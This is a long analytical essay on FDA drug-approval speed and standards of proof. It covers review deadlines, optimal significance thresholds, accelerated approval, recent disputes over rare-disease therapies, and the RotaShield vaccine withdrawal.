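The best-known sign of the FDA's new speed is its approval of AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days despite severe side effects. Henninger attributes this to the activists' pressure. But the FDA approved AZT in March 1987, a year and a half before the demonstration at its headquarters, so that protest cannot be the cause. AIDS was also a new and fatal epidemic with no approved treatment, so the possible benefit of a drug was very large compared with its possible harm. Even officials with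 no fear of blame should have hurried.

Kazman believes that people with AIDS would have had only a fraction of the treatments if they had been as poorly organised as most patients, but he does not compare AIDS with any other disease. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared diseases in a 2002 study and found that the FDA approved drugs faster when patient groups and the media paid more attention to the disease. This is better evidence than a single epidemic, although groups and journalists may also be drawn to diseases with promising drugs on the way, which the FDA might have approved quickly anyway.

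The pace at which the FDA handled valproate, an epilepsy drug, changed over time. When the agency received an application in December 1974 to test it in the United States, doctors abroad already regarded it as a drug of choice for some forms of epilepsy. The FDA put it in a class that did not qualify for faster treatment, and did not refer it to its neurology advisers until October 1977. Then, amid what Wardell called "unprecedented publicity", the agency moved quickly and approved the drug in 1978, though the foreign experience that might have justified hurrying had been available for years.

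A delay can also draw public attention without a campaign by patients. In May 1987 an FDA advisory committee voted against TPA, a genetically engineered drug that dissolves blood clots in heart attack victims. The committee wanted evidence that patients lived longer, and it worried about strokes. The Wall Street Journal ran a series of hostile articles, and the journal *Science* wrote that a regulator mishandling such a drug may have "blood on its hands". The FDA approved TPA later that year. Its commissioner, Frank Young, dismissed the criticism as the work of stock speculators. By 1990 a new study had raised doubts about whether TPA was any better than streptokinase, an older and cheaper drug. Investors and editors can put pressure on officials over a delay, but they will not necessarily choose the drugs whose delay causes the most deaths.

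### Reputation as a rival explanation

Carpenter explains the FDA's behaviour by its concern for its reputation. The agency fears blame for bad drugs, but being slow can also damage its reputation. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the FDA has a long-run interest in being known for reliable expertise and a short-run interest in being known for prompt action. Which interest prevails depends on who is watching the agency and what they can do to it.

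Both explanations fit the 1970s, when Congress was watching mainly for bad approvals. The reputational one explains AZT and valproate more easily, because an official who feared only harmful approvals would have had no reason to hurry when patients or reporters turned up. But it can be made to fit almost anything, since a slow agency can be said to protect its reputation for safety and a fast one its reputation for responsiveness. To test it, researchers have to specify in advance which audience will matter. Carpenter's 2002 study did something like this by using patient organisation and media attention to predict approval speed, and so did his later work on deadlines.

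What a reformer should do depends on which explanation is right. If officials fear only the harm from approvals, the remedy is to protect them from unfair blame. If they respond to whoever is watching, it may be enough to make sure that someone is watching for delay.

### A deadline with money behind it

Congress tried the second remedy in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies agreed to pay fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted review deadlines, its first in two decades. It had six months to review a priority drug, one that offered a significant improvement or treated a condition that had no satisfactory treatment. It had twelve months for other drugs, reduced to ten starting in 1997. The FDA was supposed to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and if it fell short, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff.

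The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. At the end of the 1980s it had been over 32 months, no better than in 1967, so reviews had been slow for two decades and sped up soon after the law changed. But the law brought both money and deadlines, and we can't tell from the averages how much each contributed. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

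The timing of approvals within each review gives better evidence about the deadlines themselves. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the approval rate among drugs still waiting, adjusting for staff numbers. For priority drugs under the new law, the rate in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, was eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the law, the rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

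For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when that was the deadline. After Congress moved the deadline to the tenth month, the rate of approvals in that month rose sharply. More staff could explain faster reviews, but not a peak that moves with the deadline.

Reviews could average 19 months despite a deadline of ten or twelve because the FDA had promised only a decision by that date, which did not have to be an approval. A reviewer can meet the deadline by turning the application down, while patients keep waiting for the drug. Carpenter and colleagues observe that a rejection often just returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation.

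### Life-years gained and lost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the benefits of the faster reviews with their risks. From drug sales and the dates of approvals and withdrawals, they estimated that the law was worth $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers and $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies. They converted the combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the law and assumes that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

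Both ends of the range equal the combined gain in dollars divided by $100,000, so the gain is not a count of people who lived longer, and it apparently includes the companies' profits. The consumers' share alone would be 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the stated maximum loss.

A more serious problem with the upper bound is that it relied on side effects that doctors, companies and patients chose to report to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. For Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, such reports gave a total of 1,349 deaths. Epidemiologists who compared patients in a Californian health plan estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. If each victim lost about 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, that comes to between roughly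 630,000 and a million life-years lost from one drug.

An FDA official objected that these deaths came from a mathematical model and were not real. It is also unclear how much of the harm from Vioxx the law caused, since a slower review might have approved the drug too, only later. If the law was responsible for half of even the lower figure, the harm would cancel the highest estimate of the gain. If it was responsible for a tenth, the gain would still exceed the harm on most of these estimates. Whether the law did more good than harm therefore depends on how often a longer review would have caught the danger, which nobody has measured well.

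Like milrinone, Vioxx was a harmful approval with victims who were hard to identify, since heart attacks are common anyway.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that looked directly for harm from the deadlines. They compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind of label, compared with 3% of the others.

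The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers and sent the journal a detailed letter, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July, Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

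The correction reduced the ratio to three, from almost five. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, which is why a few missing warnings changed the ratio so much. A gap of ten percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance. Throckmorton's objection is harder to assess. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's data won approval near a deadline, which is far from a vast majority, so the two sides were probably counting different things.

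The 2011 study repeated the analysis with drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. They also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

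One explanation is that reviewers deal with easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the end. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs with those approved after a similar length of review before the 1992 law, and reached a similar result. If the drugs approved late were simply riskier, that comparison should have removed much of the difference. Some doubt remains, because reviewers may know things about a drug that researchers can't see in the data.

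A drug can acquire a black box warning after approval and still do far more good than harm, so a later safety problem does not prove that the approval was a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on records of FDA advisory committees, that the rush may cause harm in the final stage, when officials discuss how to label the drug and manage its risks. If so, some of the harm came from poor warnings on drugs that deserved approval, and a few more weeks of review might have prevented it.

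The study also left out drugs that the FDA did not approve, partly because the agency did not make data on them consistently available. It can therefore show that deadlines may lead to more dangerous approvals, but not whether they also lead hurried reviewers to reject good drugs. Carpenter and colleagues say the deadlines may do more good than harm by speeding up decisions and reducing uncertainty. Their findings are compatible with a large benefit from faster access and some avoidable harm from the final rush.

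### What a deadline does to a reviewer

Anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and it soon loses fees. The harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear, or never appear. Before 1992, an unsure reviewer could ask for more data at little personal risk. When a deadline is a week away, asking for more time brings a definite penalty, but the reviewer knows no more about the drug than before, so the deadline doesn't improve the decision. The extra staff that the fees paid for could improve decisions, but an agency could have those staff without facing a sudden penalty on a particular day. The FDA began to relax its adherence to the deadlines in 2008.

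A deadline is also a crude measure of the harm done by delay. The law distinguished only priority drugs from the rest, so within each class a missed deadline counted the same against the FDA whether the drug would save ten lives a year or ten thousand. A target of reviewing nine drugs in ten on time gave the FDA no reason to make sure that the late ones were the least important.

Kazman proposed a measure more closely tied to each drug. Whenever the FDA approved one, someone would publish an estimate of how many people had died while it was under review. For misoprostol, he estimated 8,000 to 15,000 deaths by applying the drug's 94% reduction in ulcers to all 10,000 to 20,000 yearly deaths from ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. He thereby assumed that every patient at risk would have taken the drug and that deaths would have fallen in the same proportion as ulcers. The estimate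 is far too high for a drug's first months on sale, but the method at least gives a vital drug a larger figure than a trivial one.

In 1989 Kazman asked Commissioner Young whether such audits were feasible. Young thought they were, but said that people outside the agency should do them because the FDA could hardly meet its time limits already. An audit that covered only approved drugs would have the opposite bias to the one Schmidt described, because it would count every month spent on a good drug against the FDA and ignore the bad drugs it stopped. A fair audit would also have to estimate how many people the refused drugs would have killed.

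## How much proof a drug for a fatal disease should need

A deadline limits how long the FDA may take to decide, but not how much evidence it can demand. The statistical standard is usually the same for every disease. Researchers calculate the chance that a useless drug would do at least as well as the tested drug by luck, and the tested drug passes if that chance is 2.5% or less. They also try to enrol enough patients to give an effective drug a good chance of passing, usually 80%. This chance is the trial's power. At 80% power, one effective drug in five still fails, which is a false refusal.

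Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that medicine took these figures from other industries, mainly manufacturing. A factory that throws away a good part loses far less than dying patients do when a regulator turns down a drug that works. So they asked what the threshold should be if it depended on the harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost of each mistake

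Their model describes a trial in which n patients take the drug and another n take a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug works with probability p. If it doesn't work, it does nothing except cause side effects. N people have the disease. H is the total harm if all of them take a useless drug, and B is the total benefit they lose if the regulator refuses an effective one. A useless drug passes with probability α, and an effective one fails with probability β. The expected cost is

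(1 − p)(αH + nH/N) + p(βB + nγB)

The first half covers useless drugs, which harm everyone with the disease if they pass the trial and harm the n patients who take them in the trial even if they fail. The second half covers effective drugs, where everyone with the disease is harmed if the drug fails the trial, and each additional patient in the trial delays approval slightly. Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from that delay at γ = 0.00004 of B, the harm of refusing an effective drug, for each patient per group. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group therefore does 4% as much harm as refusing the drug.

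They then look for the trial size and the threshold that make the total as small as possible. For a trial of a given size, let d be the average score of an effective drug, measured in standard errors, when a useless drug scores zero on average. The drug should pass if it scores above

d/2 − (1/d) × ln[pB/((1 − p)H)]

If the two kinds of drug are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. The cutoff falls as B grows and rises as effective drugs become rarer.

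To estimate B and H, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on deaths and disability in 2010. They measured the severity of a disease as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

Years lived with disability carry weights between 0 and 1, such as 0.005 for mild anaemia and 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. Prostate cancer has a severity of 0.05, compared with 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, partly because it has better treatments. The same formula gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment in general, and the analysis uses this value for every drug. For pancreatic cancer, a false refusal is therefore about ten times as bad as a false approval, but for prostate cancer it is only 0.7 times as bad.

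| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version of the study, gives similar optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

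### One trial at two thresholds

Take a trial with 80% power at the usual 2.5% threshold. If the regulator raises the threshold to 27.9% and changes nothing else, the power rises to about 98.7%. Suppose that a false approval costs 1 and a false refusal costs 5, and leave out the costs of the trial itself. If half of all candidate drugs work, the expected cost per candidate is

at 2.5%: 0.5 × 0.025 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.51

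at 27.9%: 0.5 × 0.279 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.013 × 5 = 0.17

The looser threshold cuts the cost by two thirds. But if only a tenth of candidates work, there are many more useless drugs to let through:

at 2.5%: 0.9 × 0.025 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.12

at 27.9%: 0.9 × 0.279 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.013 × 5 = 0.26

Now the looser threshold doubles the cost. The two thresholds cost the same when about 21% of candidates work.

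A regulator can also choose a threshold between 2.5% and 27.9%. If a tenth of candidates work, the best threshold for this trial is about 5%. The usual 2.5% is best only if about 4% of candidates work. A low success rate is therefore a good reason to reject 27.9%, but not necessarily to keep 2.5%.

In this trial, a result that only just passes at the 27.9% significance level is evidence against the drug, because an effective drug would rarely do so badly. If the odds that the drug works were even before the trial, they fall to about one to ten, a probability of 9%. The break-even rule still barely favours approval for a disease like pancreatic cancer, because in the model, a false refusal is ten times as bad as a false approval.

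### How many candidates work

Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of candidate drugs work. They say the FDA could do better by using what it knows about each kind of drug. In their example, a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working, and the best threshold rises to 51.2%. With a threshold above 50%, the FDA would approve a drug even if the patients who took it did very slightly worse than those who didn't. If the chance is 10%, the same formula gives a threshold of about 4% and a trial of about 1,700 patients per group.

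The judges in the Abigail Alliance case cited an estimate that 5% of cancer drugs entering human trials win approval. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) puts the figure at 3.4%, but at 35.5% for cancer drugs that reach Phase III, the large trials that normally come last. The approval rate isn't quite the share of drugs that work, since some effective drugs fail and some useless ones pass. If Phase III trials passed 80% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't, an approval rate of 35.5% would mean that about 43% of the drugs worked. One half is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that a cancer drug works if it has passed two earlier rounds of testing, but much too high for a drug that hasn't yet passed those rounds.

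The estimate of B is harder to defend. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole severity of the disease as the loss from a false refusal, as if the drug would have cured everyone. But they design the trial to detect an improvement of only an eighth of a standard deviation, which is usually a small effect. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two mistakes would be about equally bad, and the best threshold would fall from 27.9% to under 4%, even if half of candidate drugs work. They also overstate the harm of false approvals by assuming that every useless drug has side effects, which biases the threshold in the other direction.

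Another estimate of the costs comes from *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023), which asked people with heart failure to choose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. Their choices implied a threshold of 3.2%, though it could fall below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients. Device manufacturers helped to pay for the study and employed several of the researchers, so any bias would probably favour a looser threshold. The result may not apply to pancreatic cancer, but it is a reason not to assume that seriously ill patients will accept almost any risk.

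### What companies and families would do

The model assumes a fixed supply of candidate drugs. But a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing a trial at a 2.5% threshold and more than one in four at 27.9%, so more companies would find it worth running a trial. If they could try again after a failure, a useless drug would have a 63% chance of passing at least one of three trials.

How much this matters depends on how many weak candidates appear. In the worked example, 100 candidates, half of which work, lead to a loss of about 51 units under the strict threshold and 17 under the loose one. Each additional useless candidate adds 0.28 units under the loose threshold, so about 120 would have to appear before the loss exceeded the original 51. The regulator can also judge repeated trials together and raise the threshold again if the quality of candidates falls.

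Early approval can also make it harder to find out later whether a drug works, because few patients will accept a placebo if their doctor can prescribe the real drug. One remedy is to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, and Congress gave the FDA the power to require this in 2022. This remedy works best if the trial has already enrolled its patients, though some may still leave to take the approved drug.

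Montazerhodjat and Lo count only harm to health, so in their model approving a useless drug with no side effects would do no harm, whatever its price. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, costs $3.2 million for a single treatment. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta Saga Has ‘Gone on Too Long’ as Competitors Catch Up*, the mother of a teenager with the disease complained in 2024 that families gave the drug's maker, Sarepta, millions of dollars and got no "facts, data and science" in return. Insurers could refuse to pay the full price until a company has confirmed the benefit. That would protect their budgets, but families who believe in the drug might then try to pay for it themselves.

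### Drugs approved before the proof was complete

Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced after the AIDS protests, gives some idea of how a lower standard of proof works in practice. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, such as longer survival or better quality of life, for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had still converted 29 to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven had no final decision yet.

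If a false refusal is five times as bad as a false approval, the break-even rule favours approving any drug with a better than one in six chance of working. The 43% is well above that, so on that weighting it does not prove that the bar is too low, as critics can claim. Some of the other drugs may also work, since a trial can miss a real benefit. The 29 conversions are more worrying, because they mean that some drugs won regular approval without ever being shown to help patients live longer or better. Patients accepted weaker evidence at the start in exchange for stronger evidence later, and in these cases they did not get the stronger evidence.

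A confirmatory trial of two of Sarepta's older Duchenne drugs, Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53, missed its main goal in 2025. Sarepta (2026) reports that the FDA is nevertheless considering whether to convert both to regular approval, based on that trial, data from ordinary medical practice and the drugs' safety record.

### Troriluzole

In 2025 and 2026 the FDA clashed with several companies over treatments for rare diseases. The main disputes were about studies that compared treated patients with records of other patients instead of with a placebo group, not about the 2.5% threshold. A statistical threshold protects only against luck. If the treated patients would have done better by one standard error even without the drug, a useless drug passes a nominal 2.5% test about 17% of the time.

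Troriluzole is a drug for spinocerebellar ataxia, a group of rare diseases in which people gradually lose control of their movements. No drug is approved for these diseases. Troriluzole's manufacturer, Biohaven, ran a 48-week trial in which 213 patients took either the drug or a placebo. According to The Pharma Letter's *Biohaven's Phase III troriluzole study for SCA misses*, both groups started at 4.9 on a scale where higher scores are worse, and the drug group finished at 5.1 and the placebo group at 5.2. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about three times in four.

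Biohaven said this was because the disease had progressed less than expected, which left little for the drug to slow. It then compared three years of data on treated patients with records of untreated ones, and this time the drug appeared to slow decline by 50 to 70%. The company's chief executive, Vlad Coric, called the result irrefutable and said the FDA had told Biohaven beforehand that a large and robust effect would make up for possible bias. But according to Biohaven's own press release, the FDA had warned that such an effect "would be needed", not that it would be enough.

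The FDA refused approval in November 2025, citing "potential bias, design flaws, lack of pre-specification and unmeasured confounding factors", according to Fierce Biotech's *'It's really a dire time for patients'*. In other words, the two groups of patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and the company may have settled parts of its analysis too late. Biohaven's first trial gives this argument some support. The patients on the placebo barely declined either, although researchers had expected them to. Anyone who had compared the treated patients only with the expected decline could have credited the drug with a difference it did not make.

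Jeremy Schmahmann, a Harvard neurologist who treats the disease, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the FDA had offered a choice between another placebo trial, which would take five to eight years, and taking randomly chosen patients off troriluzole. Fierce Biotech's *'Like talking to a brick wall'* quotes him as saying that patients on the placebo would die and that he believed this was unethical. His objection depends on the drug working, which is what the trial is meant to find out. If it works, those patients would lose abilities they might never recover, but if it doesn't, they would lose nothing. Doctors could reduce the risk by putting patients back on the drug as soon as they got worse. An eight-year trial is harder to defend, because many people who now have the disease would decline badly before it ended.

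The refusal could also have become permanent. Biohaven cut its research spending by 60% and said it would end the programme if the FDA offered no way forward. About 300 patients would then have lost access to the drug, which some had taken for eight years. But in October 2026 the FDA accepted a new application with additional analyses, according to BioSpace's *Biohaven shares pop as FDA accepts resubmission for ataxia drug*. The agency plans to consult outside experts and decide in the first quarter of 2027.

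### The Huntington's gene therapy

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease, and no approved treatment slows it. AMT-130 is a gene therapy for the disease that surgeons deliver into the brain in a single operation. In September 2025 its developer, uniQure, reported that patients given a high dose had declined 75% more slowly over three years than similar people in a separate study who had not received it. Only 12 high-dose patients had been followed for that long.

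Two months later the FDA told uniQure that it no longer considered these data adequate as the main evidence for approval. According to the company, the agency had agreed to the study's design and analysis. BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington’s gene therapy after FDA reverses course* reports that the FDA wanted a new trial with sham surgery for some patients. In an interview, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, described a treatment that sounded like AMT-130 and said it had shown "no benefit" by the end of its randomised period.

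The FDA had reasons to want such a trial. People who volunteer for brain surgery may differ from those who don't, and patients who know they have had a new treatment may try harder on tests of movement and thinking. Sham surgery would deal with both problems. The original trial included some sham operations, but many of the patients who had them could get the real treatment after a year, which may be too short to see a difference in such a slow disease. But many experts and patient groups consider it unethical to operate on people's heads for the sake of a comparison.

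In June 2026 the FDA changed its mind again and agreed that the three-year data, which it had refused to accept in November, could support an application. Makary had left by then, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the division responsible for gene therapies, has also left. Both had publicly criticised the therapy. The change therefore seems to have depended more on who was judging the evidence than on the evidence itself, as in the 1970s, when one sceptical official could hold up heart drugs for years.

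In September, uniQure (2026) reported an estimated slowing of 44% after four years, a result that chance alone could have produced (p = 0.144). On a separate measure of how well people manage everyday activities, the slowing was 61% and harder to attribute to chance. The three-year estimate, now based on 15 patients, had risen to 80%. The company argued that the four-year figure was too low because 53% of the comparison group's data were missing by then, and the people who dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. When uniQure used its older comparison group instead, the slowing rose to 54% (p = 0.041). That may well be closer to the truth, but uniQure ran this analysis after seeing the disappointing result. The change also shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison group, which was one of the FDA's original worries.

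If the true figure is 44%, a patient who waits a year for treatment suffers about five months of decline that the therapy would have prevented. But nobody can undo the treatment. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*, an article by scientists who cover Huntington's research, explains that the therapy is meant to permanently lower both the normal and harmful forms of a brain protein. Five patients had serious inflammation of the central nervous system, although all recovered.

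The FDA accepted uniQure's application on 2 November 2026, with a decision due by 1 May 2027. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the company plans a confirmatory trial in about 200 people, a third of whom will receive standard care instead of the therapy. The company hopes to start screening volunteers before the end of 2026, so the trial could be well under way before any approval. But the trial will not include sham surgery, so patients will know which group they are in.

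### The deaths after Elevidys

The FDA had been more permissive with Elevidys. It gave the therapy accelerated approval in 2023 and widened the approval in June 2024 to include patients who could no longer walk, even though the main trial had missed its primary goal. Two patients who could not walk died after treatment, a boy of liver failure in March 2025 and another patient in June. A third patient died after an experimental treatment that used the same virus to carry genes into cells, but for a different disease.

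In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. In BioSpace's *Balancing Safety Access in Rare Disease*, a communications consultant objects that this also cut off children who could walk, who had no other gene therapy and among whom Sarepta had seen no new safety problem. The FDA had some reason for a broad halt, since all three deaths involved the same virus and nobody could yet be sure that the danger was limited to patients who couldn't walk. The halt was temporary, and in November the FDA added a black box warning and limited the therapy to patients aged four and over who can walk.

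Whether Elevidys works is still disputed. The placebo group in the main trial also received the treatment after the first year, so the latest results compare treated children with patients outside the trial. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports that treated children's ability to stand up quickly declined 73% more slowly over three years. One financial analyst who had seen the data said he still did not know whether the therapy worked. Sarepta is testing Elevidys with a drug that suppresses the immune system, hoping to make it safe enough for patients who can't walk, and expects results in early 2027. Those patients are about half of all people with the disease, so if the combination works, the present restriction is also harming many people by delaying their treatment.

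### Congress investigates refusals

Alexander Schmidt said in the 1970s that he could not find any congressional investigation of a failure to approve a drug. The hearing at which Schmahmann spoke, on 26 February 2026, was about such failures. Annie Kennedy of the EveryLife Foundation, a patient group, testified that the FDA had rejected 23 rare-disease therapies since 2025, many after changing its position. She said the agency had also held 65% fewer meetings with outside advisers in 2025 than in 2024.

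Straight Arrow News' *Physician tells Senate* notes that the 23 rejections are hard to compare with earlier years, because the FDA did not routinely publish its rejection letters before 2025. The number also doesn't show how many of the therapies worked. Blaming the new leadership is not entirely fair either, since Schmahmann said his own worst meetings with the FDA took place under the previous administration. The complaint about changed positions is stronger, because a company can plan for a strict standard but not for one that changes after it has finished its trial.

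The change of leadership has not removed the requirement to prove benefit either. Fidler (2026) reports in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* that in July outside experts judged that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its treatment for heart disease caused by Duchenne. Pasculli (2026) reports in *FDA Extends Deramiocel Review for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy After HOPE-3 Amendment* that the FDA then accepted more data from the company and moved its decision to 22 November 2026.

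### Faster reviews and flexible evidence

In 2025 the FDA also began awarding some companies vouchers that promised a decision within one or two months, but it has since shelved the scheme. Such vouchers could shorten the wait, but they would not have settled any of the disputes above, which were about what counts as proof.

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January, discusses Bayesian methods. These combine a trial's results with a prior, an estimate of the drug's likely effect based on earlier information such as other trials or related groups of patients. The FDA says this may be especially useful for rare and childhood diseases, which have few patients to study.

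Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, describe a major change: the FDA no longer insists on the usual limit on false approvals if a company has substantial earlier information and uses it in the prior. The company can propose another standard, including one that weighs benefits against risks. Such a standard could take into account both the success rate and the harm from each mistake, which determine the threshold in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model.

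The danger is that companies will choose optimistic priors. Suppose a drug barely passes the 2.5% threshold in the trial from the worked example. If it had a 50% chance of working before the trial, that chance rises to about 83%, while a 10% chance rises to about 35%. A company that persuaded the FDA to accept a prior of 50% instead of 10% would greatly strengthen its case without treating another patient.

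Gelman and colleagues want companies to state the prior clearly and let readers check how much it affects the result. They also say the company and the FDA should agree on the standard for success before the trial. uniQure says it had such an agreement and that the FDA withdrew it after seeing the results.

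## Vaccines withdrawn, paused and delayed

People with Huntington's disease may accept a dangerous treatment because the disease will kill them anyway. Vaccines go mostly to healthy people, many of them babies, so parents and regulators tolerate far less harm. How much they should tolerate depends on how likely a child is to die of the disease, which varies greatly between countries.

### RotaShield

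Almost every child in the world catches rotavirus by the age of five. It causes severe diarrhoea, and children die of dehydration where their families can't get them to a hospital in time. In August 1998 the FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, and American health officials recommended it for all infants.

MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005) reports that five of the 10,000 children who received RotaShield in trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The condition is treatable but sometimes fatal. Five cases were too few to show that the vaccine was the cause, so the FDA approved it with a note in the package. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases among vaccinated babies. America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended vaccination, and Wyeth withdrew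 RotaShield in October. An early analysis put the risk at 1 in 2,500, but experts later settled on about 1 in 10,000, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines, an Update*, a World Health Organization (WHO) note.

With about four million American births a year, a risk of 1 in 10,000 means about 400 obstructions. The National Academies' *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011) puts the yearly American toll of rotavirus at about 55,000 hospital stays and 20 to 40 deaths. A vaccine that prevented 80% of both would have avoided about 44,000 hospital stays and saved 16 to 32 lives a year, so RotaShield would have killed more American children than it saved only if more than 4 to 8% of the obstructions were fatal. The withdrawal was therefore debatable even in the United States, although officials in 1999 had a higher estimate of the risk.

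In poor countries, rotavirus causes far more deaths than RotaShield would have. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) puts rotavirus deaths in Africa and Asia at about 500,000 a year. According to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, the bioethicist Charles Weijer calculated that RotaShield would at worst cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year. He called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard where one child in 200 dies of the virus. At that rate, rotavirus kills 50 of every 10,000 babies. If the vaccine gives one of the 10,000 a bowel obstruction and that baby dies for lack of surgery, preventing just one of the 50 rotavirus deaths would offset that death.

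Some health ministers were nevertheless reluctant to use RotaShield when the WHO discussed it with them in February 2000. Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland, and the ministers were right to worry that the vaccine would work less well in poor countries, as oral vaccines often do. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that later rotavirus vaccines had an efficacy of 50 to 64% in African and Asian trials, compared with 85 to 95% elsewhere. But even 50% is 25 times the break-even level. A minister who approved RotaShield would also have had to explain why local children should take a vaccine that Americans had given up.

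The ministers soon lost the choice because Wyeth stopped making RotaShield. Braine's *Rotavirus vaccine introduction in Mexico sets precedent* reports that the CDC advised other countries to keep studying the vaccine, but without a supply nobody could run further trials. Rival companies each had to test their own vaccine on more than 60,000 infants to rule out the same side effect. Mexico approved one of these, Rotarix, in 2004, and the FDA approved another, RotaTeq, in 2006, seven years after the withdrawal. The WHO did not recommend rotavirus vaccination for all children until 2009. By July 2011 no low-income country had adopted it.

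The failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries probably caused fewer deaths than the millions Bhan and Green say it may have caused. At 50% efficacy, the vaccine could have prevented at most 250,000 deaths a year, so it would have had to reach every child for eight years to save two million people. Each of its three doses cost $38 in the United States, and medicines often took 10 to 15 years to reach the poorest countries. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the children at risk, it would have saved about 25,000 lives a year, or 250,000 in a decade.

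Waiting did lead to safer vaccines. Rotarix caused about one bowel obstruction per 51,000 vaccinated infants in Mexico and one per 68,000 in Brazil. But a country could have used RotaShield until Rotarix arrived.

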